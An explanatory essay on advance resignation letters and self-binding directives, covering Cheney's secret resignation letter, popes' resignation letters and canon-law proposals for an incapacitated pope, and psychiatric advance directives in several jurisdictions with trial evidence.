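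Cheney signed a resignation letter in advance and gave it to David Addington, his counsel and later his chief of staff, with instructions to deliver it to Bush if Cheney became incapacitated. Bush would then decide what to do with it. *Dick Cheney Developed Workaround for 25th Amendment* (Blackman, 2013) quotes an account that the letter stayed secret and in force throughout Cheney's time in office. An archive now holds the letter and a memo in which Addington explained its purpose, under the title *Vice President Cheney's Unused Resignation Letter* (Cheney and Addington, 2009). Cheney described the arrangement in his 2011 memoir. Goldstein knows of no other vice president who has taken the same precaution.

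Cheney sensibly divided the job between Addington and Bush. Addington held the letter, but the final decision was Bush's, and Bush could not get the letter unless Addington produced it. While Cheney was well, he could ask for it back.

The arrangement still had weaknesses. A resignation is permanent, so if Cheney had been unconscious for two weeks, Bush would have had to choose between waiting without a working vice president and ending Cheney's career. The letter was also meant for Bush, so it would have been of little use if one attack had disabled both men. For that case, Roy Brownell (2017), in *What to Do If Simultaneous Presidential and Vice Presidential Inability Struck Today*, proposes that the Speaker consult the president pro tempore and the department heads, obtain a legal opinion, take over, and ask Congress to approve it all afterwards. The law seems to provide little for such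 a case, since even a scholar as careful as Brownell has to rely on approval after the event.

### If Addington had produced the letter against Cheney's will

American courts have generally allowed public officers to resign effective on a future date, and to withdraw the resignation for some time afterward. In *Edwards v. United States* (1880), a case about a township official in Michigan, the Supreme Court applied the common-law rule that a resignation is not complete until the proper authority accepts it. The Court reasoned that an officer owes the public a duty he cannot drop whenever he likes. In *Biddle v. Willard*, an Indiana case from the 1850s, the court treated a resignation with a future date as little more than a notice of intention. The officer could withdraw it freely before it was accepted. After that, he needed the consent of whoever had accepted it, and he could not withdraw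 it if someone else had acquired rights in the meantime.

It is unclear how far these rules apply to a vice president. The U.S. Code's *Resignation or refusal of office* (2006) requires a signed written resignation "delivered into the office of the Secretary of State" and does not mention acceptance. The 1955 memorandum released by the Office of Legal Counsel warns in a footnote that the Constitution does not say when a president's resignation becomes irrevocable, so there could be doubt about who held the office, and the same doubt would arise over a vice president.

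If Addington had given Bush the letter while Cheney was well, Cheney would still have been vice president, because the letter had not reached the secretary of state, and he could have told Bush he was withdrawing it. If Bush had forwarded it anyway, Cheney could have argued that he had authorized its use only if he was incapacitated. He would probably have deserved to win, since otherwise the letter would have let a president dismiss a vice president, which the Constitution does not allow. Congress might have settled the dispute in practice, because Bush could not have installed a replacement without a majority in both houses.

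The letter would have been much harder to use if Cheney had been confused but still able to object, for example after a stroke. He had signed it for a situation like this, but someone would first have had to establish that he was incapacitated, and no law said who. His instructions left the decision to Bush, but they were private, and Cheney would have been contradicting them. The law of agency might even have supported his objection. At common law, an agent's authority usually ends when the person they act for loses capacity, which is why legislatures had to create durable powers of attorney. On that view, Addington's authority to deliver the letter would have lapsed when Cheney became incapacitated.

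If Cheney had been in a coma, probably no one would have pressed such objections. But if he had unexpectedly woken a week after the letter reached the secretary of state, he might have tried to withdraw it, and Bush might have been glad to let him, since no replacement would yet have been in office. Once Congress had confirmed someone else, it is hard to see how Cheney could have got the job back.

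## Papal letters of resignation for illness or captivity

Popes Paul VI, John Paul II, Benedict XVI and Francis each signed a letter of resignation in case illness left them unable to govern, and Pius XII may have prepared one in case the Germans arrested him. Nobody has ever put any of these letters into effect. A pope normally serves until he dies, and under canon law, the law of the Catholic Church, no human authority can judge or remove him. He therefore has no superior to decide what to do with his letter, as Bush would have decided with Cheney's.

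Modern medicine has made the problem more pressing because a pope could now live for years in a coma or with severe dementia, as the canonist Geraldina Boni (2021) points out in *Una proposta di legge, frutto della collaborazione della scienza canonistica*. The church would have no working head during that time.

### Pius XII and the threat of arrest

Pius XII reportedly told leading bishops that his resignation would take effect the moment the Nazis arrested him. The bishops would then escape to a neutral country, probably Portugal, and choose a new pope there. According to an Italian newspaper report summarized in the National Catholic Register's *The Plot to Kidnap Pius*, the head of Italian counterintelligence, Cesare Amé, learned at a secret meeting in Venice in July 1943 that Hitler wanted to kidnap or kill the pope.

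The evidence that Pius XII planned to resign if captured comes largely from Peter Gumpel, a Jesuit who studied Pius's life for his sainthood cause. In 2006 two German authors claimed that Pius had signed a letter under which he would go back to being a cardinal if captured. History News Network's *Pius XII considered resigning to thwart Nazis* reports that Gumpel confirmed only that Pius had made tentative plans. By 2009, when First Things published *Pius XII planned to resign if seized by Nazis*, Gumpel was confirming the fuller story and had found documents in a secret archive, but these remained secret. Pope Francis, when asked about earlier resignation letters, said only that he thought Pius had signed one. Pius probably planned to resign if captured, but there is no published proof that he signed anything.

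Arrest would have been a good trigger, since hardly anyone could have disputed that it had happened. Under the current code of canon law, a resignation is invalid if the office-holder was unjustly frightened into it, so a letter that Pius XII signed in a German prison would have been suspect. A letter signed before any arrest was legally safer, although a critic could have argued that he was already afraid when he wrote it.

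### From Paul VI to Francis

Paul VI's letter, dated 2 May 1965, is the earliest known papal letter of resignation for illness. He renounced his office in case of an infirmity "believed to be incurable" or of long duration that kept him from "sufficiently exercising" his ministry, in the translation America (2025) gives. The letter also covered any other serious and prolonged impediment. He addressed it to the dean of the College of Cardinals, the body that elects popes, and asked the dean and other senior cardinals in Rome to accept his resignation. According to CathNews NZ's *Paul VI* (2018), a second letter, to the secretary of state, the pope's chief minister, went with it.

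For decades, Paul VI's resignation letter was only a rumour. A cardinal confirmed in 2017 that it existed, and Leonardo Sapienza, a Vatican official, published it in a book the following year, according to The Catholic Sun's *Resignation letter prepared by Blessed Paul VI published* (2018). Paul never needed the letter and governed until his death in 1978. In a comment for the book, Pope Francis thanked God for letting Paul carry on until the last day of his life.

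John Paul II copied Paul's wording into a letter dated 15 February 1989. He returned to the subject in 1994, two years after surgeons removed a tumour from his intestine. He wrote that he had thought God might be about to settle the matter, but the tumour was benign. He confirmed that he would resign if a presumably incurable illness stopped him from doing the job, and wrote that he otherwise felt bound in conscience to stay. Slawomir Oder, the priest in charge of his sainthood cause, published both texts in 2010.

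John Paul's final years came closest to testing one of these letters. He had Parkinson's disease, which is incurable, and was hospitalized several times. By the end, someone could have argued that he was no longer "sufficiently" exercising his ministry. Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, who as dean would have had to accept the resignation, had known about it since 2003. But the cardinals apparently took no steps to use it, and John Paul died in office in April 2005. The Irish Times' *New book claims Pope John Paul wrote draft resignation* reports that Oder's book suggests he had firmly decided to stay until he died. It is hard to imagine a cardinal telling him that he had already resigned while he could still say he wanted to stay.

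Ratzinger succeeded John Paul II as Benedict XVI and soon signed a similar letter, in 2006 according to Il Regno (2023). Benedict's secretary, Georg Gänswein, later wrote that an old friend who was a doctor had warned the pope that he might suffer another blood clot. Benedict drafted the text himself and asked Cardinal Julián Herranz, an expert on church law, to check it. Herranz kept a copy until 2013, and it ended up in the archive of the Secretariat of State. The canonist Manuel Ganarin recounts this in his chapter of *La sinodalità nell'attività normativa della Chiesa*, a 2023 volume edited by Zuanazzi, Ruscazio and Gigliotti.

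Francis wrote his letter two months after his election in 2013 and gave it to the secretary of state, Cardinal Tarcisio Bertone. He revealed this in December 2022 in an interview with the Spanish newspaper *ABC*. In Catholic News Agency's translation (*Pope Francis*), he had told Bertone that it was for use "in case of impediment for medical reasons or whatever it may be". He supposed that Bertone had passed it to his successor, Pietro Parolin, and joked that someone would now go and ask Bertone for it. A few months later, he told Jesuits in Congo that he did not know where it was. Ganarin finds it surprising that Francis was unsure who had the letter, and this does seem a careless way to keep a document that could end a papacy.

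In Congo, Francis also described the trigger differently, saying he had written the letter in case a health problem kept him from his ministry and he "was not fully conscious and able to resign". By that description, the letter would not apply to a pope who was awake but too ill to cope, whereas the phrase "or whatever it may be" could cover almost anything. Only the letter's text could settle which conditions applied, and Francis never published it.

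There is no sign that any pope signed an undated letter for an aide to date later, though the letters' secrecy may raise that suspicion. Paul VI's letter and John Paul's of 1989 both carry dates, although a file from Paul's beatification gives 2 February 1965 instead of 2 May.

### Free and properly manifested

Canon 332 §2 of the 1983 Code of Canon Law covers papal resignations in a single sentence. For a resignation to be valid, the pope must make it freely and manifest it properly, but nobody has to accept it. If the cardinals had to accept a resignation, they could also refuse it, which would give them power over the pope. Under the general rules for church offices, anyone who resigns must be in control of his faculties, and he can withdraw the resignation until it takes effect.

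Benedict XVI's resignation met these conditions without using the letter in the archive. On 11 February 2013 he told the cardinals in person that he no longer had the strength for his ministry and that his papacy would end at 8 p.m. on 28 February. Nobody had to assess his health or guess at his wishes. He later said that his predecessors had signed their letters mainly with dementia in mind, but that he had come to see that a pope could lose the necessary abilities in other ways.

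Some Catholics deny that Benedict XVI validly resigned. One argument is that he renounced only his *ministerium*, which they take to mean the exercise of the office, and not his *munus*, the office itself. La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *Benedetto XVI ha rinunciato non ha simulato* rejects this argument. In 2014 Benedict called such doubts "simply absurd" in a letter to a newspaper, according to AFP's *Pope emeritus Benedict XVI denies resignation invalid* (2014), but a pope in a coma could not defend his resignation letter this way.

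It is also unclear whether his resignation would count as free. He may have been free when he signed, but that could have been ten years earlier, and he cannot confirm that he still means it. Luigi Accattoli, the journalist who wrote the article in Il Regno, once asked Cardinal Attilio Nicora, a canonist, what he would do if the dean summoned the cardinals and read them such a letter. Nicora said he would refuse to accept it, because a pope had to resign in person and at the time. He saw no urgent need for a new pope, since ordinary church life could go on, and he thought a few months or years of papal silence might do Catholics good.

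Cardinal Mario Pompedda, also a canonist, was more willing to use the letters. He said the lack of a procedure for an incapacitated pope did not mean nothing could be done. The cardinals would need broad agreement to call an election, and an old letter of resignation would help them reach it. Accattoli thinks Nicora was right about the law, but expects most cardinals would accept the letter if the alternative was to carry on without a pope.

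Ganarin largely agrees with Nicora on the law. In his view, a resignation expresses a present decision to leave office soon, so the person resigning must be capable of that decision when he makes it public. A bishop's conditional resignation might well be invalid. He concedes that a pope's supreme authority may allow him to do what a bishop cannot, but he still objects to the secrecy, because the church is supposed to learn of a papal resignation promptly and cannot do so from a letter kept in an archive.

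One reasonable reply is that a pope might resign freely on the day he signs the letter and postpone only the effect. Similarly, a person's will takes effect years after he signs it, when he can no longer confirm anything, and the law still treats it as his own act. The pope's decision would become public when the dean published the letter, and by Gänswein's account, Benedict's letter authorized the dean to do so. A monograph on the subject by A. Codeluppi, which Ganarin cites, even recommends that popes make a habit of signing such letters in confidence.

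The comparison with a will has limits, though, because death is easy to verify and an incapacitated pope, unlike a dead one, might object. Whether his earlier wishes should then prevail is as contentious as it is with psychiatric directives. Ganarin gives the example of a frail pope who tells his closest aides that he has changed his mind about the letter. He ought to put this in writing for certainty, because if he only says it aloud, the aides might use the letter anyway or quarrel over whether to. If they suspect that he is confused, somebody has to decide whether he is still capable of withdrawing his resignation, which is very close to judging the pope.

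### Declaring a resignation or offering one

Canon 332 doesn't specify who would decide that the condition in a pope's letter had been met. Paul VI and John Paul II left this decision to the dean and other senior cardinals, who could then accept the resignation and make it effective. This is odd because a pope's resignation doesn't need anyone's acceptance. John Paul knew this rule, since he had promulgated the Code of Canon Law himself six years before he signed his letter.

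The arrangement attributed to Pius XII was instead a resignation declared in advance, to take effect if the Nazis arrested him. The bishops would only have to recognize that the arrest had happened. This fits canon law better, since the resignation is entirely the pope's own act, but such a declaration is much harder to use for illness. Dementia has no clear starting point, so if a pope declared that he resigned on becoming unable to govern, nobody could be sure when his papacy had ended, and every appointment from his previous year might be in doubt.

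An offer avoids that uncertainty, because the papacy ends on the day the cardinals accept it. But it gives them considerable discretion, especially when the wording is as loose as Paul's. Ganarin points out that the canon on a pope who cannot govern applies only when he is entirely prevented from governing, while under Paul's wording the dean could act much earlier, once he found that the pope was not governing "sufficiently". John Paul's letter did not even require a medical examination.

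The Pillar's *The perils of papal resignation notes* considers what might happen if Parolin had the power to decide that Francis could no longer do his job. The power would have changed their relationship even if Parolin never used it. If he did use it, some Catholics, perhaps including cardinals and bishops, might call it a coup and refuse to recognize the next pope. The article compares this to the Western Schism, when rival popes competed for the church's loyalty. It suggests requiring a unanimous decision from a broad group of medical, ethical and church experts. It also mentions a friend's idea that the decision should stand even if fraud is suspected, because "better a stolen see than a disputed one". That rule would prevent some disputes, but it is a lot to ask a pope to sign a letter that could be used to remove him fraudulently.

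The dean might also do nothing. If only a few people know about the letter, they can withhold it while the pope's aides govern in his name, a danger Ganarin raises for long terminal illnesses. A pope's closest officials could have stronger reasons to wait than Reagan's aides had in 1981, since they might lose their influence under his successor.

### Canon 335 and the missing law

Canon 335 covers two situations in which the church has no functioning pope. The Roman see is vacant when a pope has died or resigned, and "entirely impeded" when he is alive and still in office but cannot govern at all. In both cases, those running the church must not change how it is governed and must follow the special laws for the situation. John Paul II issued a law for the vacant see in 1996, but no pope is known to have issued one for the impeded see.

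If a bishop is in prison or incapacitated and cannot communicate with his people, canon law provides for someone else to run the diocese, and the pope can remove him if he will not recover, but nobody can remove the pope. Gianfranco Ghirlanda, a canonist whom Francis made a cardinal in 2022, nevertheless writes in La Civiltà Cattolica's *Cessazione dall'ufficio di Romano Pontefice* that a pope's certain and permanent insanity leaves the see vacant when the cardinals declare it. Boni finds no existing canon under which a pope loses his office through incapacity. By December 2022 Ghirlanda too was calling for a new law.

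In 2021, Boni and an international group of canonists set out to draft rules for when a pope cannot govern. Under their draft, the dean of the College of Cardinals would start the process together with the camerlengo, the cardinal who handles routine administration between popes. They would first check whether the pope had left instructions. If he had left none and might recover, the College would govern in the meantime, with a group of seven cardinals handling ordinary business, Boni explained in an interview for Appia Institute's *On the Papacy* (2025).

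Boni's 2021 essay proposes that if a pope's recovery seemed impossible, the secretary of state would choose five doctors from a standing list of fifteen specialists from various countries. If the doctors were unsure whether the condition was permanent, they would wait three or six months and examine the pope again. If they found that it was certain, permanent and incurable, the dean would call the cardinals together, including those over 80, who cannot vote in papal elections. Boni would require a two-thirds majority. The see would then be vacant, and the cardinals would elect a new pope.

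An article on the blog Musings of an Old Curmudgeon (2021) described the proposal as a kind of 25th Amendment for the papacy. The proposal resembles Section 4 of that amendment, including the two-thirds vote, but a president removed that way can keep trying to return, while a pope could not return to office. Boni thinks a sudden recovery would be close to miraculous and that the law need not provide for it.

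She gave more attention to how the cardinals could declare the see vacant without deposing the pope. If illness ended his papacy, his recovery would undo the election of his successor, but if the cardinals' vote ended it, they would be removing a man whom nobody may judge. She proposed that the papacy end under a law that a pope had issued, with the cardinals only certifying that its conditions had been met. Later popes would consent by leaving the law in force. This is rather weak consent to one's own removal, but each pope could repeal or change the law while he was well.

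Eduardo Baura, another canonist, still considers this a change to the essence of the pope's office as Christ established it. He would prefer each pope to sign his own letter using the safeguards in the draft, or at least to confirm the new rule expressly. Antonio Viana replies that nothing in scripture or tradition protects popes from disabling illness, and that an incapacitated pope cannot resign, so the church needs something other than a resignation. The draft allows Baura's approach, since a pope's own valid instructions would take priority over the general procedure. Ganarin would drop this exception because it weakens the law.

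Ganarin has the stronger case on procedure, because a published law would specify who must act and what evidence they need, and it could not get lost in an archive. But popes could also adopt Baura's suggestion alongside such a law, which would let each pope agree explicitly to the arrangement. That agreement could matter a great deal if Catholics later disputed the arrangement.

The idea was unpopular at first. Boni told the Appia Institute that critics accused her group of being too bold, and she resigned from the board of the international association of canonists because of the opposition. She said many people had since come to appreciate the drafts, but she did not know whether Francis had acted or would act on them.

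### Francis's last illness and Leo XIV

Francis was in the Gemelli hospital in Rome when Boni gave that interview in March 2025. After he was admitted in February, a rumour spread that he had left a resignation letter beforehand. Rome Reports' *Pope Francis signed his letter of resignation in 2013* (2025) explained that the letter was twelve years old and quoted one of his doctors, who described him as lucid. Francis joked with the medical staff and met senior aides to do some work.

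Pope Francis did not need his resignation letter while he was lucid, because he could have resigned directly. He had also told the Jesuits in Congo that he believed a pope's ministry was for life. He left hospital in March 2025 and died of a stroke on 21 April, too suddenly for anyone to need the letter.

His successor, Leo XIV, is not publicly known to have signed one. *Letter found from Pope Leo XIV to Benedict XVI* (Limbu, 2026) reports that in February 2013, as a superior of the Augustinian order, he wrote to Benedict to praise his "great courage". The Vatican's *Apostolic Letters*, a list of Leo's documents running to August 2026, includes no title for a law on the impeded see. Such a law might not appear there, however, because Boni's group drafted theirs as an apostolic constitution, a different type of document. Leo may also have signed a letter without disclosing it, since Francis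 waited nine years before mentioning his.

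## How psychiatric self-binding directives work

No cardinal has ever had to act on a pope's letter of resignation, but psychiatrists often treat people who expected another crisis and planned for it. Some legislatures have therefore had to settle questions that canon law leaves open, such as who decides that a person can no longer judge for himself, and whether he can cancel his instructions once he is ill.

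Most of these plans are ordinary psychiatric advance directives. In one, a patient who still has decision-making capacity records which medication suits him, refuses treatments he does not want, or appoints a proxy to decide for him if he loses that capacity. In a self-binding directive, he also predicts that he will refuse help in the next crisis and asks doctors to treat him anyway. Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues (2026), in *Ulysses looks back*, point out that "binding" refers to the patient's wish to bind himself. The document may have no more legal force than a request.

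Gergel and Owen explain that most advance directives suit dying patients, or conditions such as Alzheimer's disease, in which decision-making capacity does not come and go. A person with mania may be awake, articulate and angry, and often regains that capacity in about a month. In *An International Comparison of Psychiatric Advance Directive Policy* (2025), Gloeckler, Scholten and colleagues observe that people who write medical directives speak on behalf of their future selves, and that psychiatric patients may also be addressing their future selves.

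### An invented patient in Washington State

Washington State passed an unusually explicit law on these directives in 2003. *Chapter 71.32 RCW Mental Health Advance Directives* (Washington State Legislature, 2023) requires everyone who signs a directive to choose whether they can revoke it while incapacitated. Those who give up that power accept that doctors may give them the specified treatment over their objections at the time.

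Suppose that Nora, a teacher in Seattle with bipolar disorder, fills in the state's directive form while she is well. She writes that the directive should take effect when she sleeps less than four hours a night for three nights running and starts spending heavily. She consents to up to 14 days in hospital, names a drug that has worked before and rules out another. She appoints her sister Ruth as an agent who can consent to treatment for her, and Ruth agrees to watch for the signs. Nora allows herself to revoke the directive only while she has capacity. Two friends witness her signature, and she gives copies to Ruth and her psychiatrist.

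Eight months later Ruth sees both signs and calls the psychiatrist. Nora says that she has never felt better and that the directive is cancelled. The directive still stands, because she can only revoke it in writing.

The psychiatrist requests a formal assessment of Nora's capacity, and must tell her that she can have a court decide instead. The assessors have 48 hours. Until they finish, nobody may treat her unless she agrees or some other law allows it. If they miss the deadline, she is presumed to have capacity. The statute contains no procedure for fetching Nora from her flat, so Ruth has to talk her into coming to the hospital.

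There, a psychiatrist and a second clinician examine Nora to decide whether she can understand the proposed treatment, its risks and the alternatives, including no treatment, and communicate a decision. They conclude that she cannot. The psychiatrist must also obtain Ruth's consent and record in writing that Nora needs inpatient care and that no less restrictive setting would do. The hospital can then admit Nora even though she still refuses.

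Within 120 hours, or sooner if she seems to have recovered, the staff must reassess her capacity. If she has regained it, she can leave unless she meets the separate legal test for civil commitment (detention under the state's involuntary treatment law). Once she is well, she and her psychiatrist go over what happened and revise the document. The statute does not require this review, but skipping it would be unwise.

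### What makes the document bind

Nora's signature has legal force because the hospital can treat it as her consent. Without it, the staff would need her agreement on the day or grounds for civil commitment. The law also protects clinicians from civil liability if they follow the directive in good faith and without negligence, so a doctor who is worried about being sued has less reason to ignore it.

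Clinicians may still depart from the directive if the treatment is unavailable, or if following the directive would be unlawful, fall below the accepted standard of care, or endanger someone in an emergency. They must record the reason and promptly tell Nora and Ruth. Nora's consent to admission lasts only while the staff substantially comply with what she wrote about inpatient treatment. If they gave her the drug she had ruled out, they might lose their authority to keep her.

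Once Nora is in the hospital, the directive can't keep her there if she asks to leave and also acts on it, presumably by something like packing her bag and heading for the exit. The hospital must then discharge her, and nobody may restrain her to prevent this. The staff could try to have her committed, but she signed the directive partly to avoid that.

A directive can authorize no more than 14 days of inpatient treatment in any 21-day period, but Gergel and Owen put the time needed to recover capacity after mania at about a month. Many patients in Nora's position would still lack capacity after 14 days, and the hospital would have to release them or seek commitment.

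### Vermont, the Netherlands, and England and Wales

The best-known dispute in Vermont concerned a patient who wanted to use her directive to refuse treatment. State law let adults sign a durable power of attorney for health care, but another statute, Act 114, let courts override these documents for certain psychiatric patients. Nancy Hargrave, who had paranoid schizophrenia and had been in the state hospital several times, challenged Act 114. OpenJurist's *Hargrave v. Vermont* records that she had faced two proceedings for involuntary medication in 1997, and that the earlier one found her competent to refuse.

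Hargrave won in the district court in 2002, and a federal appeals court upheld the judgment in 2003, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Hargrave v. Vermont*. The appeals court held that Act 114 discriminated against people with mental disabilities, violating the Americans with Disabilities Act and the Rehabilitation Act. It also found that Vermont had not shown that respecting advance directives would fundamentally change its program, according to the opinion reproduced by the advocacy site PsychRights. *Psychiatric Advance Directives and the Treatment of Committed Patients*, a column in a psychiatric journal, concluded from the case that a state offering medical advance directives cannot exclude patients it has committed.

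The decision alarmed some psychiatrists. The same journal published a reply, headed *Hargrave v. Vermont and the Quality of Care*, to a letter that had played down the decision. The reply argued that rights to refuse treatment had worked only because somebody could always override a refusal. After Hargrave, a patient could rule out medication in advance and then sit in a locked ward without it. In Vermont, then, Nora's earlier self could have used a directive to stop her doctors from medicating her later.

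It is less clear how much of this applies today. In CounselStack's *In re L.A* (2007), the state argued that, because of Hargrave, it no longer had to prove that a patient had no power of attorney before it could medicate him. The court called that position "curious", given the statute's explicit wording. The Vermont Ethics Network's *Repealed Statute* lists the old power-of-attorney law as no longer in force, but the repeal did not by itself undo Hargrave, which rested on federal law.

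Dutch law comes closest to what Nora wanted. It has recognized self-binding declarations since 2008, after patients' organizations pressed for a way for patients to get compulsory treatment before they became dangerous. Gloeckler and colleagues place the current statute, the Compulsory Mental Healthcare Act, at the binding end of their scale because it holds patients to their advance consent and obliges clinicians to act on it, though no clinician has to provide inappropriate care. The patient specifies when the declaration takes effect. The law implies that he must have lost capacity before anyone uses it, but does not explicitly require a formal assessment at that point. He can withdraw the declaration only in writing.

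Patients in England and Wales have much less power to bind themselves. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets people refuse treatments in advance and record their wishes, but the Mental Health Act 1983 can override a refusal, and nobody can use either statute to compel doctors to detain them later. Detention requires two doctors and an approved mental health professional, often a social worker, to agree that it is necessary and lawful. In 2018, an independent review recommended advance choice documents, in which people would set out their wishes in case of detention. The Mental Health Act 2025, which takes effect in stages, provides for these documents. In February 2026, Stephenson and colleagues still described self-binding directives as lacking legal support in England and Wales.

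| Setting | Who certifies | Can clinicians depart from the document? | Position now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington State | Two professionals, or a court if the patient or agent asks | Yes, on grounds such as an emergency or the standard of care | The 2003 law remains in force, with amendments |
| Vermont | A finding in involuntary medication proceedings | Under Hargrave, the state cannot disregard a refusal just because it has committed the patient | The legislature has repealed the power-of-attorney law at issue in Hargrave |
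| Netherlands | An independent expert at signing; no explicit formal assessment in the crisis | Rarely, since they must act on advance consent | The Compulsory Mental Healthcare Act governs self-binding declarations |
| England and Wales | Two doctors and an approved mental health professional decide on detention | Yes, a request for detention only guides them | The 2025 Act provides for advance choice documents, but self-binding has no legal force |

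English patients can still write something like a self-binding directive under existing law. In a project in South East London, Stephenson and colleagues used a document in which the patient says when she wants doctors to assess her for detention. She also describes, in her own words, how she behaves when she has lost capacity and what is likely to go wrong if nobody admits her. The doctors can still decide against detention, but even if they have never met her, they can consider her own account as well as how she seems during the assessment.

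### The problem of acting early

Nora wanted help before she had emptied her bank account. But a person who still has capacity can normally change her mind, and the law should let her, since she may have learned something since she signed. So her directive can overrule her only once somebody finds that she lacks capacity, and by then the days when help would have been most useful may have passed.

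Gergel and Owen describe the problem through a real patient, P, who has had about twenty admissions. During one episode he lost everything in his flat, including the bed. He knows his early signs well: he talks fast, becomes irritable and grandiose, and starts "bible-bashing" or going travelling. When he is well, he asks doctors to detain him at that stage, even if he still seems to have some control. When he reaches it, they usually find that he is not yet ill enough for compulsory treatment.

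Washington's form seems to offer a way round this, because it lets the signer choose symptoms instead of incapacity as the trigger. Gloeckler and colleagues read the statute as allowing some people to separate the trigger from incapacity altogether. This may work for instructions such as whom to ring, or for treatment that Nora accepts at the time, but admitting her against her will still requires a finding of incapacity.

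The statute's definition of capacity makes the difficulty worse. A person has capacity if nobody has found her incapacitated under the chapter and no court has placed her under the relevant form of guardianship. Read literally, this means Nora keeps her capacity until the assessors finish, however manic she has become. If she had handed her psychiatrist a written cancellation on the first evening, it would arguably have been valid. A judge might be reluctant to read the law so literally, but it is awkward that a patient could escape a self-binding directive by cancelling it in writing before the assessment is finished.

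Under an earlier Dutch law, a self-binding directive could list signs that would trigger compulsory treatment. Gergel and Owen cite a declaration that authorized six weeks of compulsory detention and treatment for a woman with bipolar disorder if two out of eight signs appeared. The signs included unusual spending, and inviting people to dinner and buying them presents. This allows early action, but many people who are well also do these things, especially in December. Without a separate assessment, nobody could be sure that she had lost the ability to decide.

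Gergel and Owen propose to tie the directive to a capacity assessment instead. Their version would work as follows.

1. While the patient is well, she and a clinician who knows her history agree on her early signs and on a treatment. Somebody checks that she has capacity and is under no pressure.
2. When the signs appear, the clinical team offers her that treatment.
3. If she refuses, or the treatment is not happening, they assess her capacity immediately.
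4. The assessors must take the directive into account, including what she wrote about how she behaves when she can no longer decide.
5. If they find that she lacks capacity, they detain and treat her as the directive recommends, under the usual supervision of a court or tribunal. If they find that she has it, she is free to refuse treatment or revoke the directive.

The signs therefore lead to an assessment, not directly to treatment. This should help with a weakness in ordinary assessments, which often rely on how a patient reasons during a single conversation. People in mania tend to lose insight into their condition but still understand the facts. Nora might explain correctly what her medication does and still deny that she needs it. Gergel and Owen consider Washington's legal notion of capacity, which emphasizes understanding, a poor fit for such cases.

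They also answer the worry that assessing capacity in mania is guesswork. In one study they cite, 97% of patients admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity to decide about treatment. In another, assessors who used a structured method agreed well with one another. But the 97% figure comes from people who were already ill enough to be admitted, so it is weak evidence about Nora's capacity on her third bad night, which is when she wanted someone to step in.

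Another risk is that assessors will rely on the directive instead of judging the person's capacity themselves. If Nora has written that heavy spending means she has lost capacity, a busy doctor may check only her bank statement. But she could spend heavily and still be able to decide about treatment, so assessors have to examine that ability directly.

Gallagher, a legal scholar, thought that a Ulysses contract must be irrevocable even while the signer is technically competent. Gergel and Owen's directive lets a competent signer revoke it, so it would sometimes take effect too late for a patient like P. That drawback seems acceptable, since the alternative is to force treatment on somebody who can weigh it up and does not want it.

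### The safeguards

When a patient signs a directive, Dutch law requires an independent expert to certify that she has capacity and a clinician to approve the document. Virginia requires a clinician's certificate only when a patient consents in advance to treatment over her own later objection, which is a sensible way to match the precaution to the risk. Washington presumes that adults have capacity and accepts either a notary or two witnesses who know the signer. The witnesses cannot be relatives, partners, the proposed agent, clinicians involved in her care or anyone who would profit from her treatment.

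A Dutch declaration must state how long it remains valid and how long compulsory care may last. In Washington State, the signer can choose an expiry date or let the directive run indefinitely. If it is due to expire while she is incapacitated, it stays in effect until she regains capacity, unless she kept the power to revoke it while incapacitated and has done so.

Independent review lets a patient object even after her doctors have decided that her refusal does not count. In Washington she can ask a court to rule on her capacity, contest the directive, or seek an immediate order for her release. Gergel and Owen also want tribunals to check that clinicians respected the directive, since a hospital can fail a patient by ignoring it.

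Washington law also addresses Schelling's fear that others would start demanding such contracts. Nobody may require anyone to sign a directive or to refrain from signing one, and insurers and hospitals cannot make it a condition of cover, treatment or discharge. Pressure from family is harder to police. Gergel and Owen would give relatives no formal part in drafting or enforcing a directive, partly because a manic patient may turn on whoever holds that power. That would have made Nora's case much easier on Ruth, but somebody would still have had to notice that Nora was not sleeping.

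Too many safeguards can deter people from making a directive. Gergel and Owen blame the complexity of the earlier Dutch law for the very small number of people who used it. But careful drafting helped Jessica (a pseudonym), a woman with bipolar disorder in the South East London project. When she appeared depressed at a planning meeting, the team postponed it until she had recovered. Later, when she was manic, she argued that the document was worthless because she had written it while depressed. There was some truth in this, but the document included her own note that her thinking had cleared and a capacity assessment that a consultant psychiatrist had completed when she wrote it.

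Doctors eventually detained Jessica under the Mental Health Act, and almost a year later she still endorsed what she had written when well. She asked for some changes, including that nobody call the police to a future assessment unless it was necessary. Her document was in her electronic records throughout, with an alert instructing staff to read it in a crisis. But she dealt with at least 13 health professionals on her way to hospital, and only two mentioned using it to plan her treatment. Both had worked in a team that included members of the project.

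## What trials, surveys and ethical debate say about psychiatric directives

Few of the staff who dealt with Jessica mentioned using her document, yet she still endorsed it almost a year later. One patient's experience can't show whether directives help in general, so researchers have run randomised trials. The main trials tested ordinary directives or crisis plans, and none tested a self-binding clause.

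### Trials of directives and crisis plans

The most encouraging result comes from a French trial, *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022), which followed 394 adults with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder for a year. All had been hospitalized against their will in the previous 12 months. The researchers randomly chose about half to receive a blank directive and an offer of help from a peer worker, someone with personal experience of mental illness whose job is to support other patients. The directive covered treatment preferences, early signs of relapse and ways of coping. People in the control group heard about directives and could write one, but the study gave them no peer worker.

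Over the year, 53 of the 196 people in the directive group (27.0%) had at least one compulsory admission, compared with 79 of the 198 controls (39.9%). That is roughly one fewer person detained for every eight offered the help, although the difference between the groups could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 22 percentage points. The directive group also reported milder symptoms and a greater sense of recovery. Those findings are less reliable than the admission figures, which came from hospital records, because about a third of the participants missed the final interview.

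The directives themselves probably don't explain the whole difference in compulsory admissions. The directive group had 26 fewer people with a compulsory admission than the control group, but only 107 people in the directive group completed a directive, only 29 used it in a crisis, and clinicians complied with it in 22 cases. To account for the difference, nearly every directive used in a crisis would have had to prevent a compulsory admission.

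Tinland and colleagues think there may be another explanation, which is that directives make people more willing to accept voluntary admission in a crisis. Similar numbers of people were admitted to hospital, 70 in the directive group and 79 among the controls. All 79 controls had at least one compulsory admission, while 17 people in the directive group had only voluntary ones. Conversations with a peer worker might have the same effect without a document, and the trial could not separate the two. The treating psychiatrists also knew which group each patient was in, which may have made some of them slower to detain people with a directive.

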